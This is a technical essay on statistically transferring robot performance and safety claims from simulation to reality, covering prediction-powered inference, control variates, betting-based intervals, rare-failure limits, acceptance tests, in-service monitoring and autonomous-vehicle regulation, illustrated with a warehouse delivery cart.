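Randomizing a simulator supports a claim about the real cart only if some of the random draws resemble it. Prediction-powered inference corrects the simulated average with real trials, so it does not need that assumption. Badithela and colleagues cite galaxy classification as an earlier use. People label a few images, a computer vision model labels many more, and the human labels show how far off the model is on average. For a robot, the simulator makes the predictions and real trials replace the human labels.

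### The estimator

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know how often a prototype cart succeeds on a difficult route. It draws 100 sets of conditions at random and tests the cart under each set once in reality and once in simulation.

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 66 | 4 |
| Real failure | 12 | 18 |

The real cart succeeded 70 times and the simulated one 78 times, so the simulator was 8 percentage points too high on these pairs. If the simulated cart succeeds in 80% of another 10,000 deliveries, the corrected estimate is 80% − 8% = 72%. In general,

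estimated real average = average of the extra simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

This estimate is unbiased: its average over repeated data collection equals the true value. The first term averages to the simulator's mean and the second to the real mean minus the simulator's mean, so the simulator's mean cancels, however inaccurate the simulator is. For example, if the simulator produced a success every time and 70% of the real trials succeeded, the estimate would be 100% + (70% − 100%) = 70%, the average of the real trials.

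The corrected estimate is higher than 70% because the 100 conditions were slightly harder than usual. The simulated cart succeeded in 78% of them, compared with 80% of the larger sample. The method uses simulation to adjust for an unlucky draw of real trials.

The cancellation requires the pairs and the extra simulations to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from a public library, which seems to have affected their estimates. For one policy, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects, so the correction lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are harder to pick up, that drop doesn't reflect how the policy performs on the real objects. The manufacturer can check for this problem without more real trials by comparing the simulated results for the two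 groups.

Badithela and colleagues also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible, which would make an uncorrected success rate worthless. The correction removes the resulting bias as long as the pairs used for the correction are not also used for tuning.

### What the pairs are worth

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With so many extra simulations that their average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the paired differences divided by the number of pairs, n. If real and simulated results have the same variance V and a correlation of r, then

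variance of the estimate = 2 × (1 − r) × V / n

The plain average of n real trials has variance V / n. At a correlation of 0.7, the corrected estimate has 0.6 times that variance, so 100 pairs give the same precision as 100 / 0.6, or about 167, real trials alone. At a correlation of 0.5 the variance is unchanged, and below 0.5 the correction increases the variance.

The manufacturer can do better by multiplying every simulated result by a coefficient c in both terms of the formula. The simulator's mean still cancels for any fixed c. This method uses the simulated result as a *control variate*, a correlated quantity with a well-estimated mean that reduces the variance of an estimate. If the simulated and real results have equal variances, the best coefficient is r, and the variance of the estimate becomes (1 − r²) × V / n.

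| Correlation | Worth of 100 pairs, coefficient 1 | Worth of 100 pairs, best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 real trials | 110 real trials |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,026 |

In the difficult-route example, the correlation is 0.60 and the variances differ slightly. The 100 pairs give an estimate as precise as about 137 real trials would with a coefficient of 1, and 156 with the best coefficient, 0.66. If each simulated delivery were decided by a coin toss instead, a coefficient of 1 would still give an unbiased estimate, but it would be only as precise as one from 46 real trials.

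### Intervals that hold for any number of trials

For a safety claim, the manufacturer needs an interval around the estimate that holds with a stated confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one, using only the number of trials and the range of possible results. For 100 real success rates between 0 and 1, the margin is ±12 points at 90% confidence. But a paired difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the margin for the correction is ±24 points. A good simulator helps only because it makes the paired differences vary little, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take that into account.

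Badithela and colleagues therefore use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which tests every possible value of the average with an imaginary gambler. To test whether the true success rate is 50%, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the next result will be higher. A success might multiply the capital by 1.25 and a failure by 0.75. If the rate really is 50%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After 18 successes in 20 trials, the capital would be about 31. A second gambler bets on lower results. At 90% confidence, the method rules out a value once either gambler's capital has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

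The gamblers bet more when past results have varied little, so the interval narrows faster for a good simulator. The confidence level holds for any number of trials and any distribution of results within the known range.

The manufacturer can apply this to pairs in two ways. The first is to calculate one interval for the average difference and another for the simulated average, and add them. Badithela and colleagues recommend giving about nine tenths of the permitted error probability to the difference, which has far fewer data. The second is to combine all the data into one list and calculate a single interval. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, each paired difference is then weighted by 760/60, or about 12.7, to make up for the cases without a real trial. The single interval was narrower in Badithela and colleagues' experiments. Strictly, this method requires deciding at random, separately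 for each case, whether to run a real trial. Choosing exactly 60 cases makes the values slightly dependent, which doesn't affect the two-interval method.

### Robot arms picking up objects

Badithela and colleagues tested their system, SureSim, with two policies on a robot arm. They trained the first, a diffusion policy, from scratch on 200 demonstrations of putting a toy tomato on a plate, then tested it on other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model, which they fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. They computed each 90% confidence interval using 60 pairs. To average out luck, they repeated each analysis 100 times with different random selections from their real data.

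| Test | Extra simulated cases | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 700 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three starting positions | 2,100 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

For the diffusion policy, adding simulated trials to the real ones reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. Width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would have taken about 82 of them. This matches the reported saving of just over 25% in real trials. For π0 with four starting positions, the saving was just over 20%.

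These savings are smaller than the variances suggest. The variance calculation implies that, with unlimited simulation, the diffusion policy's 60 pairs would give the same precision as about 116 real trials, a saving of nearly half. The difference is partly because the interval has to hold for any distribution, which makes it wider. Each real "trial" in this test was the average of five runs with one object, so the 60 pairs took 300 real runs.

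In the third test, the gap was too large for simulation to help. Without the difficult fourth position, π0 almost always succeeded, so the real scores hardly varied. The simulated scores were lower and almost uncorrelated with the real ones. The paired differences varied twice as much as the real scores, and no variant of the method gave a narrower interval than the 60 real trials alone. More simulation couldn't change this. The researchers tested the limit of adding simulations with four starting positions, reusing simulated cases until they had 50,000, and the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

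A reliable robot may therefore benefit least, because its real results vary so little. Teams that don't know beforehand how good their simulator is can use a hedged version of the method. It assigns three quarters of the permitted error probability to the corrected interval and one quarter to an interval from the real trials alone. The overlap of the two is then a valid interval. Calculating each interval at the full error probability and reporting the narrower one would not be valid.

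### Three sets of twenty pairs

Xu and colleagues used the same estimator, with a coefficient of 1, for a robot arm that had to grasp an object shaped like the letter E. They scanned the workspace with a phone to build the simulated scene. For π0 and a newer version, π0.5, they ran 1,000 extra simulations and three separate sets of 20 pairs. They also ran each policy 300 more times on the real robot as a reference.

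| Policy | Success rates from 20 real runs | Corrected estimates | Reference from 300 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0. The paper presents this as a substantial gain in stability, but a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very uncertain.

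The individual pairs also give reason for doubt. Real and simulated runs had the same outcome in only 41 of 60 pairs for π0.5 and 45 of 60 for π0. These counts give correlations of 0.32 and 0.48. When the variances are similar, a correction with a coefficient of 1 reduces the variance only if the correlation is above 0.5. Corrected estimates from 20 such pairs should have a standard deviation of about 12 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0, no better than estimates from real runs alone. The small spread across these three sets is probably due to chance.

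Combining the three sets supports this reading. With all 60 pairs, the corrected estimates are 69.0% and 58.7%, while the plain averages of the real runs are 68.3% and 61.7%. The plain averages are slightly closer to the reference for both policies. By the same counts, the best coefficients would have made the 60 pairs as informative as about 67 real trials for π0.5 and 78 for π0.

### Control variates on driving logs

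In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to real driving. Their simulator uses a neural network to reconstruct a recorded scene, and it can render new camera views when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulations of the same scenes and added 781 scenes that they only simulated. The same driving policy controlled the real and simulated cars.

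The correlation was above 0.99 for the average closest distance to another vehicle. The variance of the estimated average fell by 82.9%, from 1.04 to 0.18. Getting the same precision from real drives alone would have required 807 drives. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations, the variance of the same estimate fell by 69.5%.

Even a perfect simulator could have reduced the intersection variance by only 85%, because the simulated average comes from a limited number of scenes. With n pairs and k extra simulations, the variance with the best coefficient is

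(V / n) × (1 − r² × k / (k + n))

The best coefficient also shrinks by the factor k / (k + n), because the method should rely less on the simulated average when that average is uncertain. In the best case, where r is 1, the variance is V / (n + k), so each extra simulated scene counts as much as a real drive. The 138 pairs could therefore never be worth more than 919 real drives. At a correlation of 0.7, the cart's 100 pairs are worth 132 real trials with 100 extra simulations, 180 with 1,000, and 194 with 10,000, close to the limit of 196.

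Even with a correlation this high, the simulator may not be accurate enough for the cart's 0.5 m rule. The distances in the real drives had a standard deviation of about 12, presumably in metres, because some intersections were crowded and others nearly empty, and the simulator reproduced these large differences. With a correlation of 0.995, the real distance in a single scene would still vary by more than a metre around the best linear prediction from the simulated one. Such errors largely cancel in an average over many scenes, but they still matter for claims about individual close approaches.

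The method did little for a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real result from the simulated result and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could not also be used for the estimate itself, and the variance ended up about 6% lower than with the 200 real trials alone.

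Luo and colleagues say that getting the same improvement without their method would have required 38% more real tests. Their variances imply about 6% more, or 213 tests instead of 200. The larger figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training. A prediction function is more useful when a team can train it on other data. In an experiment with two kinds of driving simulation, the researchers trained one only on other types of traffic scene. This used up no pairs and still raised the correlation.

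### Whether the control-variate intervals are exact

The intervals in *Sim2Val* are approximate. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the data and use it in either Chebyshev's inequality or the normal approximation. The normal approximation is reliable only for large samples. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any sample size, but only with the true variance or an upper bound on it, and the estimated variance can be too low. Choosing the coefficient with the same pairs also adds a small bias.

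This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the cart fails on 0.5% of deliveries and the manufacturer runs 100 pairs. In about 61% of such campaigns, no real delivery fails. If the simulated deliveries all succeed too, the estimated variance is zero, and the method gives a failure rate of exactly 0% with a margin of error of zero.

Badithela and colleagues tested such intervals with two versions of a simulator that differed in lighting, treating one as reality. The share of intervals containing the true average could fall as they added simulations. Chebyshev's inequality also gives wide intervals at high confidence. Its margin is 3.2 standard errors at 90% confidence and 10 at 99%, compared with 1.6 and 2.6 under the normal approximation. In their tests, when the confidence level was high enough, control variates gave intervals no narrower than those from real trials alone.

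To get both a good coefficient and an exact interval, the manufacturer could choose the coefficient from 20 pilot pairs, fix it, and apply the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to new pairs. A poor coefficient would widen the interval but not make it invalid.

### Weighting real trials by bets

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, by Chen, Mahboob and Weng, estimates the real average from real trials alone, but uses simulation to decide how much each trial counts. This differs from adding a correction to a simulated average.

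The method keeps a running estimate and a bank of simulators. Before each real trial, the bank predicts an average result, and the method bets that the trial will come out on that side of the running estimate. The size of the bet, between 0 and 1, follows an approximation of the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule that sets the stake in proportion to the expected advantage divided by the variance:

bet = fraction × |predicted average − running estimate| / predicted variance

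The fraction sets how cautious the bets are. After the trial, simulators that predicted the result well gain influence over the next bet. The final estimate is the average of the real results, weighted by the bets, so it would be the plain average if every bet were 1.

The paper proves a condition for the weighted average to have a smaller expected squared error than the plain one. If w is a trial's share of all the bets, the condition is

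V / n − sum of (w² × variance of the result given w) > (sum of w × bias of the result given w)²

The left side is the reduction in variance, and the right side is the squared bias, which arises if trials with large weights tend to have unusually high or low results. The manufacturer can't check the condition directly, because it depends on unknown variances and on the true average.

According to a second theorem, ideal Kelly bets weight each trial roughly in inverse proportion to its variance, which is the best way to combine results of unequal precision. But the paper also assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution, so past results don't change the variance of the next trial. Inverse-variance weights are then all equal and give the plain average, so this theorem doesn't explain any gain.

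The gain more likely comes from the bets shrinking as the running estimate approaches the simulators' prediction. Suppose the bank predicts a success rate of 80% for the prototype cart, and the fraction is 1. With a running estimate of 70%, the next trial gets a weight of 0.63. At 79% it gets only 0.06, so the estimate tends to stay where it is. This helps if the true rate is near 80%, but if the true rate is 70%, the estimate can stay too high until the bank's prediction improves. In the ideal version, the bets use the true average itself. This version performed best in the paper's experiments, but the authors acknowledge that it is circular, since in practice the true average is the unknown being estimated.

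In the hardware test, a small robot arm moved a bucket to a target, and cameras measured the bucket's final distance from the target. The banks contained only synthetic probability distributions, with no model of the arm or the task. Most banks gave a smaller average error than the plain average did, particularly after more trials, but one that the researchers had deliberately skewed to one side did not.

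The comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. The researchers ran 119 real trials and took 90 overlapping windows of 30 trials from them. Neighbouring windows share 29 trials, and only three complete windows fit without overlapping. The "true" value was the average of the same 119 trials, with a 95% margin of error of 13%.

The method includes a diagnostic that starts with a capital of 1 and adds or subtracts each bet's result. If the simulators provide no useful information about the direction of the next result, the capital reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so a large capital is evidence that the predictions are informative. Chen, Mahboob and Weng warn that the capital is not a probability that the weighted average is better than the plain one.

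*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the method returns a single estimate and provides no certificate for the true average. The follow-up aims to bring simulators into anytime-valid confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid even if a team checks them after every trial and stops when it likes. Without such an interval, the original method may help a team compare prototypes, but the cart's manufacturer can't use it to support a contract.

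### The limit for rare failures

SureSim saved 20 to 25% on policies with average scores of 0.25 and 0.83. That saving doesn't extend to the roughly 3,000 failure-free deliveries needed to claim a 99.9% success rate.

Suppose the manufacturer runs 100 pairs and neither the real nor the simulated cart fails in any of them. If the failure rate in a million extra simulations is 0.05%, the corrected estimate is also 0.05%, half of what the contract allows. But the real warehouse might have a wet patch, missing from the simulator, that makes the cart fail on 2% of deliveries. There is a 13% chance that the patch would cause no failures in the 100 real deliveries, which would leave the manufacturer with the same data as if the patch didn't exist.

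No statistical method can tell these two warehouses apart after a test with no real failures. A 95% confidence bound must therefore allow for a failure rate of 2%, and by the zero-failure formula as much as 3%. Running more simulations doesn't change this unless the manufacturer assumes something about the failures its simulator doesn't reproduce. With n pairs and no real failure, the test can't support a limit much below 3 / n at 95% confidence. To support the cart's limit of 0.1%, the manufacturer needs 2,995 pairs, which is as many real deliveries as it would need without a simulator.

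The corrected estimate of the failure rate can even be negative. If the simulated cart fails in 2 of the 100 pairs and the real one in none, the correction is −2 percentage points. If the overall simulated failure rate is 0.5%, the estimated real failure rate is then −1.5%.

Choosing the real trials more carefully helps only a little. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating them where the gap between simulation and reality is larger, and the estimate can stay unbiased if cases that are more likely to be selected get less weight. Suppose crowded aisles make up 10% of deliveries. Even if the manufacturer knew that the cart never failed there, it would still need about 2,700 deliveries without a failure in the other aisles to show that the overall failure rate is at most 0.1%.

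Another option is to estimate the rate of something more common than failures, such as near misses. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave measures of the worst cases to future work, but a near-miss rate is an average, so the method can estimate it. If the cart comes within 1 m of someone on 5% of deliveries, and simulation predicts these cases with a correlation of 0.7, then 400 pairs measure that rate as precisely as 784 real trials alone.

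To bound the rate of breaches using the rate of near misses, the manufacturer would have to show that at most one near miss in 50 ends within 0.5 m. That takes 149 near misses without a breach. If 5% of deliveries involve a near miss, collecting that many would take about 3,000 real deliveries. Staging near misses with dummies in a closed aisle would be quicker, but the result would carry over to real deliveries only if the staged encounters are as dangerous as the real ones.

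## Checking a transferred bound before relying on it

Suppose a warehouse operator is deciding whether to buy the cart. The manufacturer claims that the real cart stays at least 0.5 m from people in at least 94% of deliveries. This figure comes from applying the margin theorem to a simulated cart that stays at least 0.8 m away with probability 99% and a trajectory gap of at most 0.3 m with probability 95%. That rate is far too low for a cart that works among people, but it is low enough that a few dozen real runs can show whether the claim is badly wrong.

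### Where the real tests came from

The operator should first ask how the manufacturer chose its real tests, and from which list of deliveries. If the list covered only day shifts and 10% of the operator's deliveries take place at night, the bound doesn't apply to the night deliveries. The cart could fail on all of them, which would reduce its overall success rate to 0.9 × 94% = 84.6%. Tests picked for their difficulty, like the track cases of Fremont and colleagues, can't support a success rate either.

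The operator also needs to know about deliveries that the manufacturer drew but didn't complete. Suppose it drew 60, skipped six because the aisles were too crowded, and found no gap above 0.3 m in the other 54. To be safe, the operator should count the six as large gaps. The share of large gaps is then 10% instead of zero, and the claimed 5% looks doubtful.

### Pairs that someone has already used

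The next check is whether the manufacturer used the same pairs to tune the simulator and to bound its gap. When engineers adjust friction and braking delay until the simulator matches 40 real runs, they also fit some of the noise in those runs. In an ordinary linear fit with ten adjustable parameters and 40 data points, typical errors are about 29% larger on new runs under the same conditions than on the runs used for the fit. A gap of 0.3 m on the tuning pairs might be nearly 0.39 m on new ones.

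Using the same pairs to tune the simulator and to bound the gap is acceptable if the calculation accounts for it. The calculation by Lützow and colleagues does so by requiring more runs for a more flexible model. But reuse can be hard to recognise. If an engineer notices from the pairs that the simulated cart brakes too late and corrects the delay, the engineer has tuned the simulator on those pairs, even without an optimizer. A team that tries several simulators and keeps the one with the smallest gap on the pairs has also tuned on them.

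The operator can ask for the date the manufacturer last changed the simulator. Ideally, all the pairs used to compute the bound were collected after that date. If some are older, the manufacturer has to show that nobody looked at them before then.

### Fifty fresh deliveries

Suppose the operator now draws 50 deliveries at random from its own records and runs them with the real cart. Both sides agree beforehand that the operator will accept the claim if the cart comes too close to someone in at most three of them, because 6% of 50 is three. If the true success rate is only 85%, the chance that the claim survives is

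sum over k = 0 to 3 of C(50, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(50 − k) = 4.6%

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k deliveries fail. This rule therefore catches a cart that bad about 95% of the time. But it also rejects many carts that meet the claim, as the second column of the table shows.

| True success rate | Accepted with at most 3 failures in 50 | Accepted with no failures in 50 | Accepted with at most 11 failures in 118 |
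|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.6% | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 25% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 94% | 65% | 4.5% | 95% |
| 97% | 94% | 22% | over 99.9% |

A cart with a true success rate of 94% fails the agreed test about a third of the time. If the test instead used 118 deliveries and allowed at most 11 failures, that cart would fail about 5% of the time, and a cart with a true success rate of 85% would pass about 5% of the time.

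Passing the first test doesn't prove the claim. Three failures in 50 deliveries show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 85%. To prove a 94% success rate at that confidence with 50 deliveries, the operator has to allow no failures. Even a cart with a 99% success rate would pass that test only about 60% of the time.

Allowing a second set of 50 trials after a bad result would raise the chance of passing from 4.6% to 9.0% for a cart that succeeds 85% of the time.

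Fifty runs are of little use for checking the 99.9% success rate the contract requires. A cart that fails on 1% of deliveries, ten times the permitted rate, completes all 50 without a failure about 60% of the time.

The operator can learn more from the same 50 deliveries if the manufacturer also simulates each one. Each delivery then gives a gap in metres, which the operator can compare with the earlier gaps even if the cart never fails. Suppose there were 100 earlier gaps. If nothing has changed, the chance that the three largest of all 150 gaps come from the 50 new deliveries is (50 × 49 × 48) / (150 × 149 × 148) = 3.6%. If they do, the operator has reason to doubt the bound, even if all three gaps are below 0.3 m.

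### Predicting the error in a new aisle

When the cart moves to an aisle where it has never driven, the manufacturer has a simulated success rate there but no real one. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025) uses a simulator's errors in past scenarios to estimate how wrong it may be in a new one. For the cart, each aisle could be a scenario.

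The true success rate in an aisle is uncertain because the manufacturer has made only a limited number of real runs there. Suppose the cart succeeds in 90 of 100 real deliveries and in 95% of simulated ones. The observed difference is 5 points, but a 90% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 12.2 points on either side of the observed real rate. The true rate might be as low as 77.8%, so the method records a difference of 17.2 points, the largest the interval allows. It repeats this for every past aisle and sorts the results into a curve that shows what difference any given share of aisles stays within.

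To cover a share t of new aisles when each interval has confidence c, the manufacturer reads the curve at a slightly higher level:

level = c × t + (1 − c)

When c and t are both 90%, the level is 91%. This adjustment is needed because some intervals miss the true rate, which can make the recorded difference too small. Suppose the true difference exceeds some value in 10% of aisles. In at least 90% of those aisles, the recorded difference is at least as large as the true one, so at least 9% of all recorded differences exceed that value. The 91st percentile of the recorded differences is therefore at least that value.

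This formula is exact only for a very large number of scenarios. The paper's theorem for limited data adds corrections that make the guarantee much weaker. With the main experiment's 235 scenarios and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that the largest recorded difference covers about 89.5% of new scenarios. The largest-error rule gives a stronger guarantee. If a share e of scenarios have a true difference above some value, each recorded difference exceeds that value with probability at least c × e, so the chance that none of m recorded differences exceeds it is at most (1 − c × e)^m. With 235 scenarios and the experiment's average c of 87%, the largest recorded difference covers at least 98.5% of new scenarios at the same confidence.

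By this rule, if c is 90%, the cart's manufacturer would need 66 aisles to cover 95% of new aisles with 95% confidence. At 100 real deliveries per aisle, that is 6,600 deliveries, and the bound would still include the 12.2 points from the width of the intervals.

In the main experiment, four language models answered 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in the role of people with given characteristics. Iyengar and colleagues compared 200 simulated answers per question with up to 500 human ones. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions but were far off on the hardest. The survey has more than 90,000 respondents per question, so the researchers could also check the method against nearly exact differences between simulated and human answers. The method's curve was much too high with 50 human answers per question and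 closer with 500. The plotted curves use the formula for a very large number of scenarios, so the theorem's guarantee for limited data doesn't apply to them.

A further test used temperatures from one room in a research building. The scenarios were all 192 combinations of hour, weekday or weekend, and outdoor temperature band. This test is closer to an engineering application, but a complete set of combinations from one room isn't a random sample of rooms.

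The method assumes that past and new scenarios are independent draws from the same population, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. The paper leaves distribution shift and simulators whose behaviour depends on earlier steps to future work. The manufacturer therefore can't use results from 66 dry aisles for a cold store with ice on the floor. The assumption also fails if the manufacturer starts with the easiest aisles, because new aisles are then likely to be harder than earlier ones.

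### What has changed since the tests

A bound describes the cart, the software and the site as they were during the tests. The following table shows when the manufacturer can keep using the bound.

| Type of bound | After a software update | With worn parts | At a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector error | Not with a new detector, and a new controller may change which frames the detector receives | Not if the lens is scratched or the lidar has shifted | Only with similar lighting, clothing and objects |
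| One-step error | If the controller keeps to the tested speeds and turns | Not if wheels or brakes respond differently | On a similar floor with similar loads |
| Margin or allowance for whole runs | Only if gaps are no larger with the new software | Only if the pairs included worn carts | Only if the site resembles those tested |
| Corrected success rate | Not without new real trials | Not without new real trials | Not without new real trials |
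| Randomized simulator | After new simulated runs | If the distribution of parameters covers the wear | If the distribution of parameters covers the site |

Wear is easy to overlook because no one decides to introduce it. A cart moving at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops within 0.56 m. If worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 1.6 m/s², it needs 0.70 m. The extra 0.14 m uses up almost half the 0.3 m margin, even though the software and the warehouse haven't changed.

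The simulator can change too. A new version may give different success rates and different gaps, so the old bound no longer applies. If the real cart hasn't changed, the manufacturer can simulate the old pairs again without making new real deliveries, but only if nobody used those pairs to improve the simulator.

### Monitoring the cart in service

The operator can detect some of these changes by continuing to measure the gap. Each night, the manufacturer could simulate the day's deliveries under the recorded conditions and compare the share of gaps larger than 0.3 m with the 5% that the claim allows.

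The gamblers from the interval method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas can also be used to trigger an alarm. For example, a gambler could start each day with a capital of 1, which triples after a gap above 0.3 m and is multiplied by 17/19 after any other delivery. The alarm sounds if the capital reaches 1,000. If large gaps occur 5% of the time, the bets are fair, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 17/19 = 1, and the chance of a false alarm on any given day is at most 0.1%. If worn brakes raise the share of large gaps to 15%, the capital typically reaches 1,000 after about 100 deliveries, or half a day's work.

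These bets would usually miss a rise to 8%, because the capital tends to shrink whenever the share is below about 9%. Smaller bets over a longer period could detect a smaller rise, but would need more deliveries.

The records must not depend on the sensors that the monitoring is supposed to check. If the cart's detector misses a person, the cart's log won't show a close approach to that person. Ceiling cameras could measure the distances independently.

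Some assumptions are easier to monitor than the gap. The cart can record its braking at every stop, and the operator can count deliveries with loads above 300 kg or people moving faster than 2 m/s. These records may show, before anyone is in danger, that the contract no longer applies.

Service also provides the large number of runs that testing can't provide. At 200 deliveries a day, the cart completes 3,000 in 15 days, enough to support the 99.9% claim if ceiling cameras record no breach and conditions stay the same. But the people in the warehouse bear the risk during those 15 days. The operator could reduce this risk by limiting the cart's speed at first, although the results would then apply only to the slower cart.

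### What driving regulations require

Regulators of driverless cars face the same decision as the warehouse operator. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it allows manufacturers to use a virtual toolchain (the simulator together with its models and supporting software) as evidence if they show that it is credible. They must document the toolchain's purpose and limits, control its versions, and compare its results with physical tests. The manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds for the comparison, and the authority assesses them.

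In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum voted on identical rules under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 treaty, but not under the 1998 treaty, which is the one the United States, China and Canada voted under.

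The rules under the 1958 treaty were not yet in force in early October 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July. The draft counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. An official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. They cover road vehicles such as cars, buses and lorries, so they wouldn't apply to the warehouse cart.

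Manufacturers will have to combine simulation with track tests and real-world driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that the simulation tools must be credible and their limitations understood. Authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. A late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The detailed guidance was still a draft in the summer, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) dates a revised version to September 2026.

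A manufacturer can meet credibility requirements of this kind without a probability bound on the gap. The requirements call for evidence similar to what the warehouse operator would request, but the authority decides how close a match is good enough. The safety target is also qualitative. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

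### Independent spot checks

Authorities can't repeat every test, and manufacturers may not want to share their models. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) therefore proposes that the manufacturer run most of the tests, largely in simulation, and report each result only as fail, acceptable, fair or good. An independent assessor would then repeat some of the tests physically and advise the authority.

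The assessor tests a case if the manufacturer has given no result or the result looks inconsistent, and also tests some cases as spot checks. When the physical result is worse than the reported one, the assessor records a non-conformity. The vehicle loses points for each non-conformity and fails the assessment if it loses them all. After approval, the manufacturer has to upload detailed driving data so that others can monitor the vehicle.

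Spot checks catch widespread errors better than rare ones. If 5% of the manufacturer's ratings are too favourable, 20 randomly chosen checks have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong rating. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 checks. Suspicious cases are worth testing too, but the assessor should leave them out when estimating the overall share of wrong ratings.

The four ratings protect trade secrets but hide the size of the gap. If a simulated car passes a pedestrian at 6 m and the real one at 3 m, both results might be rated good. The assessor would need the distances to notice that the simulator was wrong by 3 m.

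### Choosing between simulation and the track

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) addresses how to choose a test environment for each test case. It cites a calculation that produced 10^31 possible test cases for one set of driving scenarios; a reduction method still left 120 million. Engineers therefore have to run most cases in simulation, but no single simulator is good enough for all of them.

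Their method assigns each case to a test bench configuration, which is a specific combination of real and simulated parts and their settings. They first classify the available configurations by the parts they provide, then choose the most suitable one that gives sufficiently valid results for the case. A simple model of how a car moves may be enough for one case, while another requires more detail. For the cart, the manufacturer might simulate route planning among 20 people but test an emergency stop on a wet ramp with the real vehicle.

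It is still hard to decide whether a simulation is valid enough. Steimle and colleagues note that experts commonly compare graphs of simulated and measured data by eye, which rarely gives objective evidence for a safety claim. Their own method still needs expert judgement for some inputs, and a bound on the gap could replace part of that judgement. If the manufacturer knows that the simulated distance is wrong by at most 0.3 m in 95% of runs of a certain kind, it can use simulation for cases that pass by a wide margin and test those near the limit on the track.

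An earlier method by Böde and colleagues calculates how many tests to run in each environment, given their costs. Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, explain that it assumes every test is passed and the model is valid, so only sampling error remains. The method can therefore help plan a test budget, but it can't test whether the simulator is accurate.

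### Carrying the error into untested scenarios

Riedmaier and colleagues propose a method that predicts the simulator's error from the conditions of each scenario. They demonstrate it on a UN test that checks whether a lane-keeping system keeps the vehicle in its lane in bends, where the main conditions are speed and sideways acceleration.

They first choose validation scenarios that cover the whole range of both conditions and run them with the real and the simulated car. They use a statistical measure to quantify the difference between the two cars in how close they come to the lane markings, then fit a regression model that predicts this difference from the conditions. Finally, they simulate the approval scenarios, which they extract from recorded drives, and allow for the predicted difference when deciding whether the car crosses the line.

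The cart's manufacturer could do the same with speed. Suppose the real cart passes people 0.02 m closer than the simulated one at 0.5 m/s and 0.08 m closer at 1.5 m/s. A straight line between these points gives an error of 0.05 m at 1 m/s. If the simulated cart stays 0.53 m from people at that speed, the predicted real distance is 0.48 m, so the cart fails.

This uses more information than a single bound for all conditions, but it relies on the shape of the fitted curve. The line predicts 0.11 m at 2 m/s, which would be too small if the wheels begin to skid at 1.8 m/s. The line also predicts an average, so individual runs may be worse. To turn the prediction into a bound, the manufacturer could compare it with fresh pairs and add a conformal bound on the remaining errors. That bound would hold on average over the mix of scenarios in the fresh pairs, but not necessarily at every speed.

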